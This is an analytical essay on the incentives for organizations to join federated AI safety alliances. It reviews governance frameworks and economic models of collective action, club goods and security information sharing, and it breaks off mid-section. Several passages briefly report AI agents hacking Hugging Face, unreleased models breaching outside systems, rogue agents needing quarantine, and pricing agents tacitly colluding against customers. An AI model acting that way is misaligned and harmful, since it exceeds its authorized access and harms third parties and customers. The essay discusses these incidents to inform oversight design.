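# Why organizations join voluntary AI safety alliances: incentives and the evidence for them

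## What a federated AI safety framework asks of its members and offers them

A federated AI safety framework is a voluntary arrangement among organizations that develop or run AI systems. Members keep control of their own systems but accept common rules and use shared channels to warn one another about attacks, weaknesses and failures. Interest in such arrangements has grown with the spread of AI agents, which use language models to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. One company's agents increasingly deal with another's. When something goes wrong between them, neither company has the full record of what happened or can switch off the other's agent.

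A federated AI safety framework protects people only to the extent that organizations join it, contribute to it and follow its rules. Proposals for such frameworks tend to assume that operators (organizations that develop AI systems, or run them for their own or others' use) will do all three if the benefits to themselves are clear enough. Whether they will is an empirical question, and answering it requires being clear about what membership involves.

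### What makes a framework federated

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, sorts deployments of AI agents by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organization governs every agent in the system and can inspect, change or stop any of them. In an open environment, such as the public internet, agents interact with unknown agents, and no central authority vouches for any of them. Under federated governance, which lies between the two, several organizations put agents into a shared environment under a common framework. Each organization governs its own agents, and none governs the whole system.

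Their everyday example is a flight from Sydney to Singapore. It involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, yet it is routine because both sides work within rules set through the International Civil Aviation Organization. An airline accepts those rules because it could not fly the route otherwise.

The framework has two layers. The agreement layer consists of contract terms that set out members' obligations, how they must configure their agents, who bears liability and who settles disputes. The terms may also require members to report incidents to one another and enter their agents in joint tests. The infrastructure layer provides common message formats, a shared identity system that ties each agent to a responsible organization, and monitoring of the whole population of agents. This monitoring matters because an organization that sees everything its own agents do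 can still miss a pattern that spans several organizations.

In some frameworks, the participants write the rules by mutual agreement. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a safety standards body along those lines, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). In other frameworks, a single mediating party, such as the owner of an online marketplace, sets the terms. Frameworks also differ in how closely their members' interests align. Sellers in a marketplace compete for each other's customers, whereas the 13 banks in a 2025 trial by Swift, the interbank messaging network, all wanted to catch fraudsters. The banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns while keeping customer data to themselves.

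Reid and colleagues deliberately exclude cases in which the people behind an agent break the agreement they signed. That is reasonable for a study of how agents interact, but it means their account describes a working federation and doesn't explain what would lead organizations to join one and keep to the agreement.

### Kurishita's proposal

*DPL*, Jon Kurishita's self-published series of chapters on overseeing AI systems, includes a proposal that does address the point. Kurishita describes himself as a retired cyber security engineer who now works freelance on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

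The basic unit of Kurishita's scheme is the "AI Domain", a perimeter within which AI agents run under one set of security and ethical policies. It can be as small as one person's devices or as large as a cloud provider's service. A monitoring program, the Dynamic Policy Layer, enforces the policies inside each domain. The Global Rapid Response and Intelligence Network operates between domains and is made up of specialized agents. These agents look for rogue AI systems, share signatures and behaviour patterns that help others recognize them, and try to steer them into a domain that can quarantine them. A "Federation of Ethical Agents", a decentralized body of AI systems, would govern the whole scheme.

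He is explicit that success depends on widespread adoption, and that organizations must see "clear and compelling benefits" in taking part. His benefits fall into five groups:

- security, through protection from rogue AI systems and access to the network's threat intelligence (information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they use);
- reputation, including a "Trusted Domain" status that would work as a certificate;
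- market demand from consumers, business customers and investors who prefer or require membership;
- easier compliance with regulation, perhaps including a safe harbor, a legal rule that shields an organization from some liability if it meets stated conditions;
- shared resources, such as automatic security updates, a common store of knowledge and outside expertise.

The proposal is untested. Kurishita's rollout plan begins with an internal proof of concept and leaves the refinement of the incentives to a later trial with trusted partners. He offers no evidence that any of the five benefits has led an organization to join anything. He says that consumers "may" come to prefer systems inside such domains and that regulators "might" create safe harbors. The benefits are therefore best read as hypotheses, though reasonable ones, since each benefit could in principle change a manager's mind. But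 a benefit is a reason to join only if it outweighs the burden of joining and the organization could not get it otherwise. His discussion of incentives addresses neither condition.

### What membership costs

Fees are the most visible demand on members. They help pay for staff and secure channels, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists stable funding among the things an information-sharing body needs to last. For a large AI developer, the fees are probably a minor demand compared with the others.

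Engineering work is harder to budget for. In the kind of federation Reid and colleagues describe, members have to adapt their agents to common message formats, connect their logs to a shared identity system and sign records of what their agents do. In Kurishita's scheme, a firm can begin with basic controls around an open-source model, but the full monitoring layer needs a closed model that the firm runs in-house. A company that rents its model from a vendor would have to switch to an in-house model to get full protection. *AI Security Priorities* sensibly recommends that sharing systems fit participants' existing security operations.

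Members also risk helping their rivals, because a useful safety report reveals where a product is weak and sometimes how it works. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, warns that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear competitive disadvantage, regulatory penalties or legal liability. Concern for their reputations also makes companies reluctant to share. Reid and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents mostly record dramatic failures, while the subtle ones that companies find internally stay inside the company.

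Sharing information can expose a company to legal risk. A written account of a failure may later be used as evidence of negligence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points to cyber insurance, where forensic findings that could have prevented later incidents are buried for fear of creating such evidence. Competitors who exchange information also have to consider antitrust law, which forbids them to coordinate against customers. The Frontier Model Forum observes that organizations will rationally limit what they share if taking part in a sharing forum triggers a duty to report to a regulator.

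Finally, members accept limits on their own conduct. Some are mild, such as a rule that a person must approve large transactions, but others reduce profit. For example, several retailers' pricing agents could each learn, without communicating, that competitors match every price cut and often follow a price rise. Prices would then drift upward, to the retailers' benefit and at customers' expense, so a marketplace that forbids this is asking members to give up money. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36 per cent after sellers in markets of two or three adopted pricing algorithms (these were not language models). Kurishita bans fully autonomous agents from every domain and would let the network, in exceptional circumstances, order a member to block communication with a particular agent. A cautious general counsel would want to know who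 decides when this exception to "local control" applies.

### Which benefits outsiders can share

A lighthouse guides every ship that passes, including those whose owners did not help pay for it. FindLaw uses it as the classic example of a good from which nobody can be excluded. The owners who don't pay are free riding, which means they benefit from others' contributions without contributing themselves. A spillover is the part of an alliance's benefit that reaches organizations outside it. A member-only benefit, which economists call a club good or a selective incentive, is something of value that members receive and the alliance can deny to outsiders.

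A benefit that outsiders get anyway gives them no reason to join, however large it is. For each benefit on Kurishita's list, and for some that he discusses elsewhere or leaves out, the table shows whether outsiders also get it.

| Possible benefit | Can the alliance deny it to outsiders? |
|---|---|
| Early warning of attacks and weaknesses | Partly. A closed channel gives members a head start, which ends when the news leaks or a vendor publishes a fix. |
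| Fewer rogue agents and attackers at large | No. An agent that members have quarantined cannot harm outsiders either. |
| Public trust in AI generally | No. A disaster avoided helps every company in the industry. |
| A certificate or trusted status | Yes, if the alliance polices the label and buyers can recognize it. |
| Business from customers who require membership | Yes, but the customers make that decision and the alliance does not. |
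| Easier compliance or a safe harbor | Only if the law ties it to membership. Lawmakers could offer it to anyone who meets the same standard. |
| Shared tools, test environments and expertise | Mostly. Members can reserve staff time and test environments, but not tools they release under an open licence. |
| Permission to deal with members' agents in a shared environment | Yes. Whoever runs the environment can refuse entry. |
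| A vote on the rules | Yes, although the rules may affect outsiders if they become law or custom. |

Most of the answers in the right-hand column depend on whether the alliance opens its services to non-members, which has yet to be decided. Opening a warning service would make it a spillover rather than a member-only benefit, but an alliance that exists to make AI safer has good reasons to do so. The Frontier Model Forum has so far shared only with member firms, though it hopes to distribute tools more widely and raise the level of safety knowledge across the industry. Doing so would reduce what an organization loses by staying out.

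Environmental programmes have faced the same difficulty. Economists use the term *Green Clubs* for schemes in which firms voluntarily meet environmental standards, improving their own reputations as members while providing cleaner air for everyone. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Darnall, Ji and Potoski, 2014) observes that the member-only benefit is most often a certificate that signals the firm's performance to consumers and others. A certificate is easy to withhold, but it is unclear whether buyers of AI systems would look for one.

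An alliance can be useful even if it offers almost no member-only benefits. *The strength of weakness pseudo clubs in the climate regime* (2020) argues that climate initiatives with vague boundaries and minimal exclusive benefits can be valuable because they can solve technical problems, such as how to measure emissions, that block later action. An AI alliance might similarly settle what counts as an incident, though that would be a more modest achievement than getting rivals to tell each other about their incidents.

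The airline in the earlier example stands to lose the route. Sellers in some federations of AI agents would face a similar loss, because they cannot sell in a marketplace if they refuse its terms. A pool for safety information offers no such immediate benefit, and an operator that stays out can keep trading as before. Evidence that companies accept a marketplace's rules therefore does not show that they would accept those of a safety alliance.

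### Joining, contributing and complying

Joining an alliance, contributing to it and complying with its rules each place a different burden on an organization, which can take on one without the others. A company may follow an alliance's published rules without joining, for example. Contributing means giving information or effort, such as reporting an attack, lending staff or building a shared tool.

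The accord on AI that several companies signed with the United States administration illustrates the gap between joining an agreement and contributing to it. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates for putting the accord into practice. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Because no deadline had passed, a company could be a signatory in good standing on the day of the meeting without having hired an auditor or put those standards in place, so no one could have judged safety practice by counting signatories. None of the milestones that the White House announced required a company to tell the other signatories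 about its failures.

People still use membership counts as evidence of more than joining. In July 2026 Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition for developing and sharing tools for AI safety and cyber defence. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that a questioner later suggested to Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, that members might not be committed to sharing information with rivals. Weatherford conceded that success depended on the participants and that some would ask whether sharing was best for their company. He then pointed to how many had joined and to the hundreds more waiting for approval, but those figures don't measure whether members contribute.

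### Four explanations

Four explanations are worth testing for why an operator would do any of these things. More than one can be true, and different explanations can apply to different outcomes. For example, a company may sign for one reason and report its failures two years later for another.

The simplest explanation is that organizations join for benefits. Kurishita takes this position, with the refinement that the benefits have to be exclusive to members. Managers have to justify spending to owners, which is hard when competitors get the benefits of safety spending for free. If membership brings something valuable that outsiders cannot have, organizations need no pressure to join. On this view, membership should be highest where member-only benefits are largest, and an alliance that gives everything away should struggle to recruit.

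A rival explanation is that organizations join mainly because of pressure from law, customers or a recent disaster. Nvidia's alliance appeared only days after agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The usefulness of shared defensive tools can hardly have changed much in a week, but public attention had. Tech.eu also quotes Weatherford as saying that Nvidia wanted "to get ahead of the conversation" in Washington about new laws. Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* reports that OpenAI joined more than 130 companies in a call for coordinated action after unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models had caused breaches of outside systems. This timing is only suggestive, because companies also learn from a disaster what protection is worth. Later behavior could help distinguish the two explanations, since effort driven by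 pressure should fade as attention does, unless a new law or another incident renews it.

Another possibility is that operators already want to cooperate but are held back by legal or competitive risks. Security teams at rival firms face many of the same attackers and could save each other work, but the firms' lawyers may reasonably worry about antitrust or liability, or the firms may fear that a competitor will exploit what they disclose. Extra rewards would not remove these obstacles. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) makes this argument about antitrust and proposes an exemption modelled on the one in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers American companies that exchange information about cyber threats. If this explanation is right, sharing should rise once such protection exists, even without new benefits.

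The least hopeful explanation is that enough organizations will join only if they are compelled to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that much of the harm from AI falls on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to prevent it, and that there is limited evidence on the long-term effects of the voluntary measures some developers have adopted. Even the threat of harm to the industry itself may not be reason enough. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, yet each still gains by cutting corners while its competitors bear most of the losses. A mandate might therefore raise developers' profits by preventing an accident that would destroy public trust. Reid and colleagues find a similar trap among agents that draw on a common resource, where an organization that tells its agents to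 hold back soon loses out to those that do not. Their remedy is enforcement by the shared framework, which binds only its members. A company that expects to profit from others' restraint can decline to join, and a voluntary alliance cannot compel it to.

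## Economic models of the decision to join

Economists have studied refusals of this kind since the 1960s, mostly those involving trade unions, lobbies and treaties. Their models contain no data on AI companies, but they show what would have to be true for a self-interested operator to join, and some of those conditions can be checked.

### Common interests and clubs

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that firms with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if every firm is rational and all of them agree on what would help. His example is a competitive industry in which all the producers want a higher price, which they could get by producing less. But one producer's cut barely raises the price, so that producer bears the whole cost of the cut and gets only a small share of the gain. Each therefore produces more, and all of them end up worse off. The producers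 face the same problem if they try to fund a lobby for a tariff, because the tariff would protect all of them, including those who did not pay.

Olson argued that when one member of a large group holds back, the others do not notice, so they do not follow and the effort does not collapse. He also gave loyalty little weight, observing that no major state in modern history has been able to support itself on voluntary contributions, despite the patriotism it can call on. He concluded that a large group needs coercion or a separate incentive that goes only to those who contribute.

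Olson's conclusion is weaker for small groups. Suppose, for illustration, that a shared warning centre would cost $10 million a year and be worth $40 million to an industry. A company that receives 30 per cent of the benefit gains $12 million, so it would pay for the whole centre if it had to, but a company that receives 20 per cent gains only $8 million and would not. Even a small group tends to get less of a shared good than would be best for it, because the largest beneficiary stops paying once it has as much as it wants for itself. The others then add nothing, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

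The Palgrave Dictionary of Economics gives two conditions, either of which can be enough for collective action, though usually only after a long time: the group is small, or it has access to selective incentives. Both are relevant to AI. The accord with the United States administration has six signatories, while Nvidia's alliance had hundreds of applicants waiting.

James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, also from 1965, analyzes goods that people can share while excluding others, such as a swimming pool. Each new member lowers everyone's share of the cost, but beyond some point the pool gets crowded. According to an introduction to his work from Essential Scholars (2023), the best number of members depends on the size of the pool and vice versa, and Buchanan solved for both at once. Nobody can free ride on such a club because only paying members can swim.

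### A worked example

Most alliances that share safety information fall between Olson's tariff and Buchanan's pool, because outsiders get part of the benefit.

Suppose an alliance has n members. Joining costs a company c dollars a year, and each existing member's information is worth v dollars a year to it. A share s of that value reaches outsiders anyway, through leaks, published fixes and a general fall in attacks. A company that joins receives v × n. If it stays out, it still receives s × v × n. Membership buys only the difference, so joining pays when

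(1 − s) × v × n ≥ c

Let c be $300,000, v be $20,000 and s be 0.25. Each existing member then adds $15,000 to the gain from joining, so 20 members are needed to cover the cost. This is the alliance's critical mass, the number of members at which joining starts to pay for the next organization without a subsidy. If s is 0.75, each member adds only $5,000 and the critical mass is 60.

Suppose members also get something outsiders cannot have, such as use of a test environment, worth $200,000 a year from the first day. The information then has to cover only the remaining $100,000. With s at 0.25, seven members are enough.

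| Share of the information's value that reaches outsiders | Critical mass, information only | Critical mass with a $200,000 member-only benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 20 |
| 1 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

In the bottom row, Olson's tariff, outsiders get everything that members get, so recruiting more members gives the next company no more reason to join. In the other rows, an alliance becomes more attractive as it grows, and the difficulty is getting started. Without the test environment, the first company to join would pay $300,000 and receive nothing. An alliance that falls below its critical mass can also keep losing members, since each departure gives the rest less reason to stay. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) examines such tipping points and "domino exits" among organizations that train a model together without pooling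 their data.

In the example, a company's best choice depends on what the others do, so the organizers face a different problem from Olson's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes his case as a many-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not contributing, whatever the others do. If 30 companies each agreed to sign on condition that all the rest did, each would pay $300,000 for information worth $435,000 that it could not get outside the alliance. They would need a way to commit at the same time, but not a subsidy.

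If companies decide one by one, too few will join, because a newcomer ignores the value it brings to others. Suppose 10 of an industry's 50 companies are members and s is 0.25. An eleventh would receive $150,000 in benefits from joining but pay $300,000, so it stays out. Yet its information would be worth $200,000 to the ten members and $195,000 to the 39 companies still outside, bringing the total benefit to $545,000. On these figures, the benefit to the industry exceeds the cost of a new member once two others have joined, but the newcomer doesn't recover its own cost until 20 have. The ten members could each offer the newcomer $15,000 to cover its shortfall and still gain $5,000 each, but each would prefer that the other nine pay.

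The formula counts every member as a contributor, which is an optimistic assumption because members decide separately how much to share after joining. Other models cover that decision.

### Why stable agreements can be small

In the example, a large alliance holds together because members who leave lose information. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce and whose members would lose nothing of that kind by leaving. Such a treaty is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) reports that the early papers on such treaties, including Barrett's, found that typically only two or three countries will join without additional incentives.

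Barrett models ten identical countries in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. Each country pays for its own pollution cuts, and each additional unit costs more than the last, while all ten benefit from the total. Signatories choose the cuts that maximize their joint benefit, so whenever a country signs, the existing signatories also cut more. With no treaty, each country cuts 40 units and the ten gain 38,000 in total. If all ten signed, each would cut 400 units and the total gain would be 200,000.

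The treaty stops growing at three signatories because a fourth country would gain less by joining than by staying out. A fourth country that stays out cuts 40 units and gains 6,200. If it signs, it has to cut 160 units, which adds 3,000 to its costs. The rise in total cuts is worth only 2,400 to it, so its gain falls to 5,600. With three signatories, the ten countries' combined gain rises to 57,200, and this increase is about 12 per cent of the one that full cooperation would bring.

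Barrett found that agreements are small where much is at stake. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), each country either cooperates or does not. Suppose that cooperating costs a country 4 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. One country acting alone loses 1, while two acting together gain 2 each. A third would get 5 by joining them but 6 by staying out, so it stays out.

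Now suppose that there are 150 countries, that cooperating costs a country 149, and that each country that cooperates gives every country a benefit of 1. If all of them cooperate, each gains 1. If one leaves, the other 149 only break even, so they lose nothing by stopping. Every country can see that the agreement depends on its participation, so all 150 sign. Their combined gain is 150. With the earlier costs and benefits, the 150 countries could have gained a total of 66,900 if they had all cooperated, but only two would do so.

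A coalition can discourage its members from leaving if the others can credibly threaten to stop cooperating. When cooperation is very valuable, the remaining members would hurt themselves by stopping, so a country can leave and expect the rest to continue. An AI alliance that prevented disasters would have the same problem if its benefits reached everyone, because its members would be unlikely to stop preventing disasters just to punish a company that left.

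Barrett's results depend heavily on his assumptions that nobody can keep outsiders from the benefits (an s of 1 in the example), that the countries are identical, and that members cannot bind themselves in advance to a punishment they would later regret. The results also depend on the shape of the costs and benefits. Under other formulas in the FAO report, the stable number of signatories ranges from none to all. Barrett conceded there that his conclusions came from "rather special models", though he thought they reflected a basic incentive to free ride. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* finds that stable agreements may be much larger once countries trade fuel and goods, but notes that this is an improvement only if emissions fall further as a result.

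Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, under which countries are phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Barrett attributes this partly to the payoffs, because a ban was worth so much relative to its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one regardless of what others did. The treaty also discourages countries from staying out by restricting trade with those that do. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable penalty.

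Barrett warned against applying his results directly to firms, because firms can sign contracts that courts will enforce. This difference matters more for compliance than for joining, since no court makes a company sign. In Barrett's simplest model, agreements were no larger even when every signatory could be trusted to keep its word.

### Where the assumptions give way

All these calculations assume that an organization knows what cooperation is worth. But a company can't inspect the information before receiving it, and much of the value lies in preventing attacks from succeeding. If the company guesses that each member's information is worth $10,000 when the true figure is $20,000, it will wait for 40 members instead of 20. It would then stay out of an alliance of 25, even though joining would be worthwhile. A free trial might correct the mistake more cheaply than adding another benefit.

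The example also gives every member's information the same value, however many others have already reported. But reports overlap, and the fortieth account of the same attack adds little. If overlap keeps the total value of the information to a member below $400,000 a year, then with s at 0.25 joining will not be worth the $300,000 cost, however many members there are. Information can also lose value because the people it concerns react to it. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) models banks that pool signs of money laundering. The launderers watch which transactions the regulator freezes, then split their payments or switch routes. Attackers who learn what an alliance looks for could adapt in similar ways.

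Other information is valuable because rivals lack it. A company that has found a cheap way to stop its agents leaking customer data has an advantage in selling them, and it loses some of that advantage when it tells a competitor. The annual cost in the example would have to include this loss, which is likely to grow with the number of competitors in the alliance. A hundred companies can read the same warning without crowding each other as swimmers do, but a member may speak less frankly to a hundred companies than to ten. If members will be candid only in a group of 15 or fewer and critical mass is 20, the alliance cannot be both large enough to sustain itself and small enough for candor.

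Members also differ in how much they add to a coalition. Ni and colleagues find that when a coalition's value comes from dealings between its members, a firm's contribution depends on how much it deals with the others, not on its size. Two mid-sized operators whose agents trade with each other constantly may therefore learn more from one another than from a much larger operator whose agents never interact with theirs. The result is theoretical and illustrated with synthetic banking data, but it gives organizers a reason to ask whose systems interact before they count members.

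### When a few operators hold most of the information

Members' size sometimes matters, because a handful of operators see most of the attacks or run the most capable systems. In a modified version of the example, three large operators each have information worth $150,000 to any other member, while a small operator's is worth $5,000. With s at 0.25, a small company would gain $337,500 by joining an alliance of the three, so those three are a critical mass by themselves. Without them, a critical mass would take 80 small members.

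The three large operators have the least to gain from the information, which makes it hard to recruit them first, even though that is the obvious plan. Each learns mainly from the other two and would lose only $225,000 by staying out, which is less than the cost of joining. Twenty small members would make up the difference, but the small companies are waiting for the large ones to join.

Olson's small-group argument suggests a way around this problem. If a large operator also has the most to lose from an attack or a public backlash, it may pay more than its share even if others free-ride. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) takes a similar view of safety research: AI developers and states are unlikely to contribute equally, but it is still worth having some of them fund a "safety commons" that others exploit. This reasoning depends on large operators having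 a large enough stake, which should be checked, because most of the harm from a big company's failures can fall on other people.

Bargaining is also easier among a few parties. In *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, the final chapter of the FAO report, Barrett cites the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which succeeded with just four parties. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* suggests limiting climate negotiations to the twenty or so largest emitters. For AI, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that choose how fast to develop their systems. In the model, the threat that both will race later can give each firm a reason to hold back now.

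That threat works only if each firm can tell what the other is doing. A company may notice a rival's release of a more powerful model sooner than it notices that the rival withheld an incident report, so cooperation on pace does not guarantee cooperation on information. Even willing firms have to find each other and agree on terms, so *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) includes a search cost that AI developers incur if they make a deal without an intermediary.

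### Excluding outsiders and protecting everyone

Unlike a swimming club, an AI safety alliance can't ignore outsiders, because an outsider's failure may harm its members and the public. Excluding outsiders gives companies a reason to join, but it also leaves some of the systems that matter unprotected.

With the original figures, if an alliance of 25 in the industry of 50 publishes more of its warnings, raising s from 0.25 to 0.75, each outsider gains another $250,000 of protection a year, or $6.25 million across all 25. But what a member would lose by leaving falls from $360,000 to $120,000, while membership still costs $300,000. Members who act on that calculation will leave, and soon there will be few warnings to publish. If the alliance stays closed, it keeps its members, but the other half of the industry still misses most of what they know.

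An alliance can also give away its warnings and reserve something else for members. In this case, a separate benefit worth $180,000 a year would keep the 25 in the alliance. If the alliance published everything, that benefit would have to be worth the full $300,000. Olson thought that large lobbies survived this way, because people joined for other services and the lobbying was a by-product. An AI alliance might offer test environments, expert help or a recognized certificate. The benefit must be worth more to members than it costs to provide, or the dues that pay for it will cancel it out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that researchers have likewise proposed extra incentives for states to sign AI treaties, such as a share in the benefits of AI, although the main reason for such a treaty would be to reduce risk.

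Another compromise is to warn members first and everyone else later. If an attack develops slowly, a month's delay would preserve much of the reason to join and do outsiders little harm. But an attack that spreads between agents in hours would compromise outsiders before the warning reached them, and their agents could then infect members' agents. For such attacks, an alliance would do better to warn everyone at once and rely on its other benefits to keep members.

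Those other benefits, even if generous, may mainly attract companies that are already careful rather than the operators whose failures do the most damage. A careless company has little use for a test environment and may fear what an auditor would find. It might still install a free fix, which would protect the people its agents deal with even if it never joined.

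## Economic models of what members share after joining

A company that has joined an alliance still has to decide how much to tell the other members. In the earlier example, each member of the 25-company alliance receives the others' information whether or not it reports anything itself. Reporting takes staff time and may be embarrassing, and most of the benefit goes to other companies. Because companies join for the information, the alliance is effectively below its critical mass of 20 if only 12 members report.

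Economists have studied this decision mainly in cybersecurity, where firms exchange accounts of attacks and ways to stop them. Their models differ on whether self-interested firms would share anything.

### When a partner's information replaces a firm's own spending

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each protect a set of confidential data. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security and what fraction of its security information to share with the other. A breach costs a firm a fixed amount. The model assumes that neither firm gains customers when the other is breached, which removes the obvious competitive reason to withhold information.

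The information a firm receives works like additional security spending. Let x be the firm's own spending, y its partner's spending and θ the fraction of the partner's information that the partner shares. The probability of a breach, P, depends on x and on θ × y. If a breach would cost the firm L, it chooses x so that

−(∂P/∂x) × L = 1

The firm keeps spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. When the partner shares more, the firm's next dollar usually prevents less loss, so the firm stops spending sooner. Its spending also protects the partner, but the firm ignores that benefit, so the two firms together spend less than would be best for both.

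Suppose each firm would spend $10 million on its own, and a dollar's worth of shared information replaces exactly a dollar of spending. If both share half of what they know, each can cut its spending to $6.67 million and be as safe as before. If firm A then stops sharing while firm B continues, B must spend $10 million again. A receives half the benefit of that larger budget, so it needs to spend only $5 million. Withholding saves A $1.67 million and costs B $3.33 million. B can make the same calculation, and if both withhold, each is back to spending $10 million.

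This is why Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms will share nothing without a further incentive. (Their formal statement of the result reverses an inequality, but the derivation and the text both show that a firm's costs rise as it shares more.) Sharing itself costs nothing in the model, so a firm withholds only to keep its partner spending. A firm gains from withholding only if its partner shares. If B shares nothing, A spends $10 million whether or not it shares.

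Forcing the firms to share would lower each firm's total cost, but it would not necessarily make them safer. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that receives its partner's information cuts its own security spending so much that its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. The firm is still better off because it saves more than the added risk is expected to cost it, but customers whose data it holds might be worse off. Under another formula for the breach probability, sharing makes the firm safer.

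Gordon and colleagues suggest that the alliance charge each member for its partner's actual losses from breaches, then pay it a fixed sum equal to the losses expected if both firms shared fully and spent the right amount on security. If both did, the charge and the payment would cancel out on average. But the alliance would need to know each firm's losses and how much its spending reduces the chance of a breach. Members would also have to pay for a competitor's failures, which AI companies would probably resist.

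### When customers care about security

In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) reach a more hopeful conclusion by including customers in their model. Two firms with competing products first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices.

When firm A shares information, it risks losing customers if news of its weaknesses gets out. In January 2003, for example, the software security firm NGSS cut its ties with CERT, a reporting center sponsored by the US government, after claiming that CERT had passed NGSS's information about a vulnerability to third parties. A's information also helps firm B, and customers who know about the exchange trust B's product more.

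In this model, A still has a reason to share, because a stronger rival competes less on price. When demand for B's product rises, B raises its price, and A can then charge more without losing as many customers to B. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that the cost of leaks is small at first and grows quickly as firms share more, so the firms share some information but not all of it. When one firm shares more, the other responds by sharing and investing more, whereas in the earlier model it cuts its spending.

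Fiercer competition can raise or lower the gain from sharing, depending on what makes it fierce:

- If the products become closer substitutes, the gain rises. Price cuts do more damage in such a market, so the firms have more reason to avoid them. This result holds only if one firm's security spending does not take too many customers from the other.
- If customers become more sensitive to price in general, the gain falls. Each firm sells less at any given price, so it earns less from whatever sharing does for demand.
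- If the information lowers a rival's cost of serving each customer, firms have less reason to share it, because the rival can then undercut them.

The two models differ on whether firms share voluntarily, which Gal-Or and Ghose attribute to how sharing affects demand. In their model, customers reward a firm for what it learns from its partner. If customers instead react badly to the exchange, their model, like the other, predicts that firms will share nothing.

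For AI companies, the hopeful result depends on whether customers can see what members share. A company can advertise that it belongs to an alliance, but customers cannot normally tell whether it has reported anything in confidence. They may reward membership alone, which would give companies a reason to join but not to contribute.

Customers would also pay for some of the sharing through higher prices. Gal-Or and Ghose still find that society would benefit from more sharing than firms choose. An alliance that set sharing levels to maximize its members' joint profits would come closer to the level that is best for society, provided the members did not use it to fix prices. They therefore recommend laws that let an alliance coordinate sharing but not prices. They also find that a firm shares more if it commits before its rival, because it expects the rival to follow. An alliance might therefore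 benefit from persuading one prominent company to commit publicly to a level of reporting before approaching the others.

### Competing AI companies and their suppliers

Many companies that use AI rent a model from a supplier, and their rivals may rent the same one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The firms bear the cost of such accidents. The supplier can pay for safety training that improves the model for everyone, and each firm can pay for training that improves only its own version.

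The competing firms spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals, and part of its gain comes at their expense. However, each firm spends less on safety when there are more competitors, because it has less business over which to recover the cost of safety training.

Tsoy does not model information sharing, but the formulas show what a firm would give up by sharing. With five firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), a small reduction in accident costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to a firm when it alone benefits as when all five do. A firm that tells its rivals how it fixed its chatbot therefore loses more than half of the fix's value to it. It may get four other fixes in return, but it would gain even more by receiving those without sharing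 its own.

Telling the supplier has a similar drawback, because the fix also reaches the firm's rivals. The supplier also has reason to do too little safety work, because it negotiates a separate fee with each firm and receives only part of the value that the work creates. The firms could all gain by paying it to do more, but separate negotiations do not produce that deal. An alliance that included the supplier and its customers could in principle arrange joint funding.

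When the supplier does invest more, the firms cut their own safety spending, much as the partners do in Gordon and colleagues' model, but total safety does not fall. Tsoy also finds that moving part of the firms' existing liability to the supplier leaves safety spending unchanged, because the supplier raises its fees to cover the cost. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks, so it has little bearing on the rogue agents that worry Kurishita.

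### How repetition can sustain sharing

These models treat sharing as a one-time decision, but alliance members deal with each other for years. A member that withholds information may later receive less from the others.

Suppose two firms each have information worth $300,000 a year to the other, and disclosing it costs a firm $100,000 in staff time, lost advantage and reputational damage. The table shows what each firm gains or loses in a year.

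| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gains $200,000; B gains $200,000 | A loses $100,000; B gains $300,000 |
| A withholds | A gains $300,000; B loses $100,000 | Neither gains anything |

If the firms deal with each other only once, A is $100,000 better off withholding, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both withhold and give up the $200,000 that each could have had.

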